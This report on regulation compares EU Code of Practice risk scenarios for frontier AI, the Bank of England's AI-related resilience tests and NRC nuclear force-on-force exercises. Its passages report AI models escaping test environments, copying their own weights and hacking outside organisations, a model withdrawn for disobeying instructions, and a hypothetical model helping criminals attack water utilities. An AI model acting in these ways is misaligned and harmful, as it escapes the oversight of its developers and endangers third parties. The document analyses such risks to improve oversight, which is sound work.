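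Examiners, whether public or private, would miss the cloud provider's part in the Saturday problem if they looked only at developers. The July FRONTIER text requires developers to plan, report and submit to assessment, but places none of these duties on the cloud provider in the example. An examiner could find the developer's plan sensible and never learn that the cloud provider intended to erase the evidence.

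## What scenarios must AI providers write under the EU Code of Practice?

The European Union already expects frontier developers to write their own severe scenarios. This duty comes from a code of practice under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A company starts with a harm its model might cause, works out how that harm could happen and how likely it is, then decides whether the risk is low enough to release the model.

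### The law and the Code

The Act calls companies that put models on the market "providers" and gives the heaviest duties to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and a systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from attackers.

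The scenarios come from the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Article 55 does not mention them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. A provider can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, and a provider that doesn't must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. However, the Code's opening objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

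The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so it has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would bind about 5 to 15 providers.

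The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, which began in August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models went ahead, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

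The European Commission can now request documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 93* lets it request safeguards if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion of sales could be fined up to €600 million. The fines are for breaking the Act rather than the Code, so to fine a provider for a weak scenario, the Commission would have to argue that the provider had failed to assess its risks properly.

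### One scenario from start to finish

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the procedure in full. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory first lists the systemic risks that its model might pose, drawing on broad types such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. Whatever else is on the list, it must include four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps somebody to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
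- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, for instance by finding flaws in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for "each identified systemic risk". The "number and level of detail" of the scenarios must also be appropriate. The glossary defines such a scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". There is no template, minimum number or required level of severity, so a provider could write one paragraph about cyberattacks or fifty pages.

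Suppose a provider has a new model that is good at finding software flaws, and the provider writes the following scenario for cyber offence (the scenario and its numbers are invented). Four criminals with ordinary hacking skills subscribe to the model under false names. Over three weeks, they get it to find an unknown flaw in the remote-access software that 200 European water companies use, and to write a program that exploits the flaw. One Friday night they lock 40 of the companies out of their pumps and demand a ransom. Some towns have no running water for five days, and the damage comes to €400 million.

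The provider now gathers evidence that does not depend on the model (Measure 3.1). It might find out how many such gangs are active, how quickly water companies repair their software, and what rival models can already do. It also tests the model (Measure 3.2). It might give 20 programs with hidden flaws to a version without safeguards, which finds and exploits the flaws in 6. It might also hire people to try to get the normal version to help with an attack. That version's only safeguard so far is training to refuse such requests, and the testers succeed in half of their attempts.

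The provider must then build its risk modelling (Measure 3.3) on the scenario. It breaks the scenario into the steps the criminals would have to complete and assigns a number to each. The first column of figures uses the test results above, and the second uses results from a later round of tests with stronger safeguards.

| Step | Refusals only | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that try in a year | 20 | 20 |
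| Share that get past the safeguards | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that get a usable flaw from the model | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those that strike before the companies repair the software | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Average damage a year | €300 million | €60 million |

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity but does not specify its form. The provider could report the whole calculation or just call the risk "moderate". Reporting the calculation would at least let outsiders dispute its assumptions. They might object that real water companies' software is harder to break into than a test program, or that the figure of 20 gangs is a guess, since nobody has a long record of such attacks.

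The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own set of risk tiers (Measure 4.1). A tier is a level of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and each set must include at least one that the model has not reached. The chapter also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may have failed to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose the provider's third tier for cyber offence begins at 8 of the 20 test programs, its fourth begins at models that can carry out a whole attack alone, and its safety margin is 3 programs. The model managed 6 programs. Adding the margin brings the total to 9, so the provider treats the model as having reached the third tier.

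The provider's framework, which sets out its tiers and procedures, calls for more than refusals at that tier. Measure 4.2 commits a signatory not to proceed while it judges a risk unacceptable, so the provider adds safeguards (Measure 5.1) and repeats the assessment. It limits security work to customers whose identity it has checked and runs software that blocks attempts to write attack programs. The hired testers now succeed in 10% of attempts, which lowers the estimate to about one attack every seven years. The provider decides that this is acceptable, and the chapter sets no figure that would have required a different decision.

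The new safeguards leave the model's score at 6, so the model stays in the third tier. The provider could have approved the release because it had added the safeguards that its framework sets for that tier, giving very little weight to the €60 million estimate. It has to consider the estimate but need not base its decision on it. In a bank stress test, by contrast, supervisors compare the loss in the scenario with the pass mark.

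All of this assumes that the criminals use the model through the provider's service. If they stole the weights, they could probably remove the safeguards, and the same calculation would give 1.5 attacks a year. Commitment 6 therefore covers theft, and here the chapter does set a minimum for every signatory. Their security must aim to stop an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This is the closest the chapter comes to prescribing a scenario. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

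The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7), normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the provider must justify its decision to proceed, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the water scenario, one such condition might be the online spread of a trick that gets past the safeguards a third of the time. The list of required contents does not name scenarios, but they are part of the risk identification, whose results the provider must describe.

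A provider acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but can omit the detailed analysis. The AI Office might therefore not see the reasoning behind the water scenario until three weeks after the public gets the model. The provider must usually update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

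After the release, the provider keeps monitoring how people use the model (Measure 3.5). If the attack happened, the provider would have two days to report it to the AI Office as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days if it counted only as a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers could dispute whether five days without water is irreversible. The five-day limit would apparently also apply to the Saturday escape described earlier, because the chapter's definition of a breach includes a model copying its own weights. The developer would have to report the escape by Thursday, two days later than under the July text of the American FRONTIER Act.

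### How it compares with a bank stress test

The Code's procedure is closer to a careful risk assessment than to a stress test. A stress test would start where the water scenario ends, when the taps have run dry. The provider does not have to show who would close the criminals' accounts at midnight, or whether it has a phone number for any of the 40 water companies. The chapter commits signatories to put named managers in charge of responding to serious incidents and to give them staff and money, but it does not commit anyone to test these arrangements.

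The results also can't be compared across companies the way banks' results can. Suppose a rival provider has an identical model with identical safeguards, but assumes that 5 gangs a year will try instead of 20, and that a successful gang will hit a single water company and do €10 million of damage. It calculates 0.0375 attacks a year and average damage of €375,000 a year. The first provider's damage figure is 160 times as high, entirely because the two companies chose different assumptions.

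A company that wants to release its model has good reason to prefer the rival's version. It also has reason to worry that a grim, detailed scenario might be used against it in court after a real attack. The AI Office could object that the rival's scenario is not "appropriate", but it would have to win that argument separately for each provider and each risk.

There is still a serious case for letting providers write the scenarios. A provider has usually worked with its model for months before anyone outside sees it, and may be the first to notice that the model is unusually good at, for example, operating industrial pumps. An official list would probably have been written before anyone knew to include that. It would also go out of date quickly. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini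 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market. All three were far behind the frontier by late 2026. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. If officials revised a detailed list of scenarios at that pace, it would be out of date most of the time.

Still, this is a better argument for letting providers do the analysis than for letting them choose every scenario. In 2009, American banks estimated their own losses, but they all had to assume the same recession. The AI Office could set one common scenario for each of the four specified risks, and providers could add as many others as their models required. Broad categories also go out of date more slowly than detailed scenarios. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, and these incidents fit easily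 within the chapter's 2025 definitions of cyber offence or loss of control.

The AI Office could probably start setting common scenarios without a new law. Measure 2.1 commits signatories to consider relevant information from the office when they identify risks, and the Commission can request information to check whether a provider complies with the Act. The office could presumably publish the water scenario, with 20 gangs and 40 companies, and ask every provider what its own assessment implies about it, which would make the answers much easier to compare. But a signatory would only be committed to consider the scenario and could reply that it was unrealistic for its model. The office would then need people with enough expertise to dispute that.

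### What the companies have published

Outsiders can see very little of the scenarios. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Worked-out scenarios also belong in the assessment of a particular model rather than in the framework. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe the provider's tiers, safeguards, procedures and forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier.

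The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework illustrates the difference. A model reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery of usable flaws. This definition and a short explanation of why such a model would be dangerous are enough for a tier. But the framework does not identify an attacker or a victim, or follow an attack through its stages, as a provider would have to do to calculate anything like the table above.

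Developers already had such policies before the Code was final. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the companies' voluntary commitments with the Code's third draft, but it came out in the same month as the final Code, too early to show how companies would carry out the scenario duty. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's description of its own compliance helps readers see what it thinks it has promised, but not whether the scenarios in its Model Reports are any good.

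The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office set up and chairs, is the natural place to agree on something more uniform. According to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the group's purpose is to get signatories to apply the Code coherently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, included a discussion of how providers could learn about risks by analysing how people use their models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Records of real misuse could eventually replace the guess about 20 gangs in the water scenario. But CADE's summary mentions no agreement on the number, severity or format of scenarios.

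The meeting came closer to a firm position on "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something unsafe. The Anthropic provision that Mengesha pointed out is one. The AI Office told signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. Without those limits, a provider could concede in its scenarios that the water attack was quite likely and still release its model, on the ground that the criminals would have used somebody else's.

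### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He found the office very cooperative before August and more demanding since. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

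*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' attacks on outside organisations. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. Officials could ask similar questions about scenarios. If a provider's loss-of-control scenarios had not included an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company, they could ask why, and whether the provider has since added one.

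Checking the answers is harder. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to get better at verifying claims about test results and computing power. For scenarios, the EU would need officials who can rerun the tests and judge whether a 10% success rate for hired attackers is believable.

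That takes staff. In 2025, the chairs endorsed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and they complained that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission introduced a new enforcement team of 38 people in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 2009 bank test took more than 150 people, who had only two economic scenarios to work with and decades of experience in examining banks.

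The incidents have also exposed doubt about which models the duties cover. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. It may apply, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, sale and use, and the Code commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On a strict reading, a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own research would not have to write a scenario for it.

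## How do financial supervisors test firms that depend on AI?

The EU Code puts its duties on the companies that develop models, whereas financial supervisors oversee banks and insurers, which deploy them. A British survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, roughly those whose failure would matter most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If one of those suppliers failed, or if criminals got hold of a better model than the banks had, a supervisor would want to know which services would stop and for how long. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank and main banking supervisor, has fairly detailed plans for finding this out.

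### What Parliament asked for

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank of England, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under financial supervision.

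The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge and listed years of surveys, guidance and meetings with firms. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead doing scenario analysis, in which staff work out a range of ways AI could affect the economy and markets, then check that its existing stress tests cover them. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

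Breeden also described research in which the Bank and foreign counterparts simulate AI trading agents to learn when the agents would "herd", or all sell at once. Suppose ten funds each let an agent manage £1 billion of bonds, and every £1 billion sold adds 0.5 percentage points to a fall in the price. If all ten agents sell once the price has fallen by 3%, the fall grows to 8%. If one agent would sell at 3%, the next at 4% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 3.5% and no other agent sells. Funds that build their agents on the same model may well end up closer to the first case.

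No agent in this example malfunctions. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) reports that the committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, made a similar point in November. The committee was also concerned about agents that manage money for consumers. If many of these agents responded to the same news by moving savings out of a bank, the bank and the authorities would have less time to react.

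The simulations could help to design safer agents, and Breeden suggested studying how agents' goals could take account of public policy. But the simulations are research, and firms don't have to demonstrate anything in them. Their usefulness also depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that funds end up using. In November, the committee thought that financial firms still made little use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system, so there is little real behaviour to compare with the simulations.

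A proper test of market shocks may come later. The Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI turmoil is one option for the Bank's next "system-wide exploratory scenario", which examines how banks, insurers and funds would affect each other under a common shock. The Bank had not decided as of October. Its current exercise, on private markets, already assumes that AI companies lose value during a deep recession. That tests whether the financial system could cope with disappointing AI, but not whether it could cope with trading agents that all sell at once.

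### The resilience test

A bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to make a payment, and the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* deals with that kind of failure. In the last completed test, the Bank wrote hypothetical disruptions, and participants modelled the effects, supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. The Bank examined whether the disruption could spread through financial losses, interrupted services or a loss of confidence.

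The Bank rotates its invitations among all systemic firms, meaning those whose failure could damage the wider financial system, and participation is voluntary. The test is exploratory, so firms don't pass or fail. The Bank publishes its findings by theme, describing what participants found difficult as a group without identifying which of them did worst.

| Exercise | Who takes part | Scenario | Findings |
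|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 stress test | Providers and users of a retail payment scheme | Corrupted payment data | Published March 2023 |
| 2024 stress test | Providers and users of wholesale financial services | Operational disruption | Published |
| 2026 stress test | Systemic firms that accept the invitation | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Due summer 2027 |
| October 2026 simulation | The financial industry | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Related to the 2026 stress test |
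| December 2026 exercise | Financial authorities | Several frontier AI incidents at once | None published yet |
| 2027 stress test | Systemic firms that accept the invitation | Frontier AI | Test not yet run |

The 2022 test showed that firms need to plan to reduce the harm from a failure as well as to restore the service. If a customer's wages don't arrive, the bank can look for another way to deliver them and can lend the customer money until they arrive. After the test, the Financial Policy Committee revised its own "impact tolerance" for payments, which is the amount of disruption it thinks the financial system can withstand.

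The difficulty in 2024 was that when attackers get into one firm's systems, other firms may cut their links to it to protect themselves. If the firm runs part of the system that settles trades, cutting every link could do more damage than the attack. Participants also needed to know whether they could prioritise payments that matter for financial stability over other customers' payments without breaching their duty to treat customers fairly. The FCA clarified how the duty applies.

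Because the test carries no penalty, a bank has less reason to hide its weaknesses than it would in a capital test. It also has less reason to fix them, although the Bank of England can presumably raise them again in ordinary supervision. The harder problem is that participation is voluntary. A bank that knows its backups are poor might prefer not to take part, though turning down an invitation from its own supervisor would be awkward.

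### From a cloud failure to frontier AI

The Bank launched the 2026 test in April and aligned it with the industry's own simulation. Cloud failure is a realistic scenario, since outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft in 2026 disrupted many firms at once. Testing for it is also the closest existing test of dependence on AI, because many banks reach their AI models through a cloud provider and could lose them, along with much else, if that provider failed.

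The next test, in 2027, will involve frontier AI directly. The Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed the plan in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. The test will cover how individual institutions and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

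The Bank's governor had explained some of the thinking behind this in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July (Bailey, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee had used three indicative scenarios for AI and cyberattacks. The outcome depends on how quickly firms find and fix their weaknesses, whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders, and how soon attackers get the best models. Bailey expected future tests to give more weight to attacks that hit several firms or shared suppliers at once, and to give firms less time to respond.

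He also pointed out that AI could cause disruption without any attacker. A test that assumes an attacker would miss this. Models now find software flaws in large numbers, and firms have to install the fixes. Suppose a bank installs 100 urgent fixes a month and one in 500 causes an outage. It would have an outage about every five months. With 1,000 fixes a month, it would have two outages a month, or four if its engineers had to cut their checks short and the failure rate doubled.

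Bailey mentions in his letter some remedies that a test might lead to. The Bank could expect certain firms to be capable of a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling critical systems from scratch on clean machines, or to have a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service in the meantime. A supervisor could check either fairly objectively, for example by asking a bank to rebuild its payment system over a weekend and seeing whether it was running on Monday.

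Business Quarter describes the 2027 test as mainly about sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption that follows. Even a bank that had never bought an AI model would have to show that it could withstand these. The test may therefore reveal little about dependence on AI unless the Bank also includes a scenario in which a widely used model fails or its supplier withdraws it.

The December 2026 exercise examines the authorities themselves, particularly how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. It makes sense to rehearse this before testing the banks, because financial authorities could have gaps like the missing weekend court order in the Saturday escape. For instance, two agencies might each expect the other to tell people whether their money is safe.

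Finance has a small version of the scenario library that Mengesha proposes. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together firms and authorities and ran the October simulation, has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. Firms can use these scenarios in their own exercises.

### Testing the bank and testing its AI supplier

The result of a stress test can depend heavily on which company the supervisor tests, as a hypothetical case shows. On a Monday morning, an AI developer withdraws a model worldwide because it has not been following instructions. A bank uses the model to check 2 million payments a day for fraud. The model flags 1% of them, or 20,000, for review by staff, who can handle 25,000 a day. The bank switches to its older software, which flags 5%, or 100,000, leaving 75,000 unreviewed each day. By Wednesday night, 225,000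 payments are held up awaiting review.

Supervisors testing the bank would ask whether the old software still works and who can decide to let small payments through unchecked, which would clear much of the backlog but lead to more fraud. The bank should be able to answer these questions about its management even if it knows almost nothing about how the model works.

Suppose ten banks use the same model, and each plans to switch to the same second supplier, which has enough spare computing capacity for only three of them. Each bank's plan looks fine on its own. The supervisor would discover the problem only by giving all ten the same scenario and comparing their answers, which is probably the best argument for a prescribed scenario here. Knowing in advance which firms depend on which suppliers would also help, and new British reporting rules will give the authorities a better view of firms'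 important suppliers from 18 March 2027.

The developer would face different questions, such as how quickly it could offer a safe older version, which customers would get it first, and whether the banks would be warned on Sunday night or find out when payments stopped. A bank can't answer these for its supplier, and a contract may not settle them either. Even good answers would show only that the service was reliable. The Financial Policy Committee wants specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, to test models' capabilities and controls.

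### What a critical third party must show

The critical third parties regime gives British financial supervisors direct authority over some suppliers for the first time. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee it jointly. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* explains that a designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the broad principles that apply to financial firms. Tech Monitor adds that designated cloud providers must conduct resilience tests and regularly assess themselves.

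The regulators' detailed rules, published in November 2024, require something quite close to a stress test. For each service the financial system relies on, the supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also keep a playbook for handling incidents and rehearse it with a representative sample of the financial firms it serves. The supplier largely chooses its own scenarios, as providers do under the EU Code, but here a supervisor with continuing powers can challenge the choice.

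If the Treasury designated the developer in the Monday example, the developer might set a four-hour limit on outages of its fraud-checking service. It would have to show that it could restore the service by noon after, for example, losing a data centre or after an intruder damaged its systems. People at several banks would take part in the rehearsal, and one of them might mention that the banks were all relying on the same backup supplier.

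But such a limit could work against safety. The developer withdrew the model because it was not following its instructions, and four hours may be far too short to find out why. A developer worried about breaching its limit might leave the model running, or restore it before understanding the problem. A financial supervisor mostly wants the service to stay up, whereas an AI supervisor would sometimes want it to stop immediately. They could reconcile these aims by including a safety shutdown among the scenarios and judging the developer on whether it could offer a safe substitute. A government could also order such a shutdown more easily if banks had rehearsed losing the model.

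So far no specialist AI developer faces these duties. The FCA announced in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that oversight of the first four suppliers, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, would begin on 13 July. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the regulators oversee only the specific services that are important to the financial system.

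The Treasury has therefore done roughly half of what the committee asked. It expects to designate few suppliers overall, but the law sets no limit, and the Treasury plans to keep adding them where necessary. There is a fair case for starting with cloud providers, because a bank can often keep working without its AI model, though slowly, while losing its cloud provider might stop it altogether. That case will weaken as banks hand more work to AI agents and keep fewer people who know how to do it.

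The Financial Policy Committee acknowledged in November that the regime under which developers could be designated would only partly address some frontier AI risks. The regime applies to suppliers, so it wouldn't reach a developer that sold nothing to British banks, even if its freely downloadable model helped criminals attack them. The committee considers such models a growing threat because they are cheap to run and users can often remove their safeguards.

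### Plans elsewhere

Insurance Journal's *ECB Reviewing Banks' Plans to Tackle Cyber Threats From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is reviewing plans that banks have submitted for dealing with cyber risks from the most advanced models. This is closer to Mengesha's filed plans than to the British test, but the central bank has also used set scenarios. In 2024, it had 109 banks work through a cyberattack that got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems.

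The EU has its own regime for critical technology suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*, regulators assess whether the designated companies have suitable arrangements to keep their services to financial firms resilient. Cloud providers designated in both the UK and the EU could face two sets of questions about the same failure, so British and European supervisors would save everyone work by agreeing on a common scenario.

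American regulators have focused on how banks manage their suppliers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Regulators Extend Third-Party Risk Comment Deadline to Dec. 16* (2026) describes a joint proposal on supplier management for banks and credit unions, and a separate Federal Reserve plan for small community banks. Better supplier management might prompt a bank to consider what it would do without its AI model, but each bank would do this separately, so ten banks could rely on the same backup without knowing it.

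An international scenario would make sense, because the same few developers and cloud providers serve banks in many countries. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries and which Bailey chairs, has taken some steps towards one. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August, after models had attacked outside systems during security tests. He called on technology providers as well as financial firms to prepare for severe disruption at many firms at once. The board has also consulted on twelve sound practices for using AI in finance, including one on cyber risk. But it has no power to run a test itself or make companies follow the practices. National supervisors would have to do that, and British supervisors currently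 have direct authority over only nine suppliers.

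## Could nuclear security rules be a template for protecting AI models from theft?

Most of the tests described so far begin after something has gone wrong and examine how well an organisation responds. If somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model, a good response has limited value, because the thief can keep running the copy whatever the developer does. A supervisor would therefore also want to know whether the developer can prevent the theft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested something similar for decades. It tells nuclear power plant owners which kinds of attackers they must be able to defeat, and mock attackers then try to fight their way in.

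The official description of the attackers is called the design basis threat, and the mock attack is called a force-on-force exercise. The departments of Energy and Defense also use such exercises, but according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, the commission knew of no other federal regulator that ran them at private sites.

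### From the threat to the mock attack

eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* sets out the public part of the threat in about a page of federal regulations. Plants must prepare for well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and who know which equipment to destroy. They may come as one group or several, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An employee may help them by passing on information, or by switching off alarms and joining the fight. Plants must also prepare for cyberattacks and for bombs carried by land vehicles or boats.

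The regulation doesn't give the number of attackers, the exact weapons or the size of the bombs. These are in classified or restricted documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that staff can update these documents as intelligence changes without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within its scope. To choose the number of attackers, staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of past terrorist attacks.

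Each owner designs its own defences against this threat, and the NRC reviews and approves the plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited four plants for *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). One had a lot of open ground and had put sensors far from the reactor to detect intruders early. Another relied more on guards in bullet-resistant posts inside the plant, at points any attacker would have to pass.

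By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must evaluate each plant with a force-on-force exercise at least every three years. According to an NRC staff background paper, inspectors first spend a week touring the site and using a model of it to talk through attacks. They also write a scenario aimed at the plant's weak points, with help from serving members of the US special forces. Two weeks later, mock attackers arrive with laser weapons and blanks. They try to reach a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. One team of guards fights them while another protects the plant against real attackers.

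The defence fails if the attackers "destroy" everything in the target set. Officials told the GAO that inspectors do not leave until the owner has corrected the problem or put a stopgap in place.

### Who deals with a stronger attacker

The threat covers only attackers that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and the NRC does not intend it to be a worst case. The NRC therefore excludes aircraft attacks, since stopping a hijacked jet might take missiles that only the armed forces may own. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for protection against aircraft, often giant steel shields around the plants. The commission refused, but required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. A separate rule, from 1967, exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials at the time were worried that Cuba might attack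 reactors in Florida.

The armed forces, the police and other agencies share responsibility for stronger attackers, but the NRC expects a plant's guards to resist those attackers as well as they can. Several commenters wanted a clear line between the owner's job and the government's, and the NRC replied that such a line was neither possible nor desirable. That position is reasonable up to a point, because guards under fire should not have to work out whether the government has become responsible for stopping the attack. But the exercises don't directly test how the police or other outside agencies would respond, so a plant can pass without anyone learning whether help would arrive in time. The NRC did hold a tabletop exercise on aircraft attacks with the military and the FBI in 2006.

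### How often the guards lose

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 57 of the 68 plants then operating had faced an earlier version of the test by 1998, and guards at 27 of those 57 (47%) could not stop the mock attackers. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has criticised the commission's security rules for more than twenty years.

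Defenders now lose mock attacks much less often. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Of the 33 mock attacks, the defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Inspectors cancelled three more because of bad weather and a government shutdown. From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with none in 2020 or 2024 and never more than two in a year.

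Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year, which roughly agrees with the commission's figures. With 18 inspections a year, one failure is 6% of the sites tested and two are 11%.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall from 47% reflects better security. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC increased the number of attackers, and plants spent more than $1.2 billion on security by the industry's own count, so security probably did improve a lot. But the NRC also redesigned the exercises in 2004, so the old and new results are not directly comparable. A more convincing argument for the exercises, from the staff paper, is that they still expose weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in written plans, even at plants that have been through several.

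All eight failures led to "Green" findings, the lowest grade, meaning very low security significance. That label is strange, because a real attack with the same result would probably have seriously damaged the reactor. The quick repairs partly justify the grade, but a plant's managers could reasonably conclude that failing has little consequence for them.

### Notice, realism and the industry's influence

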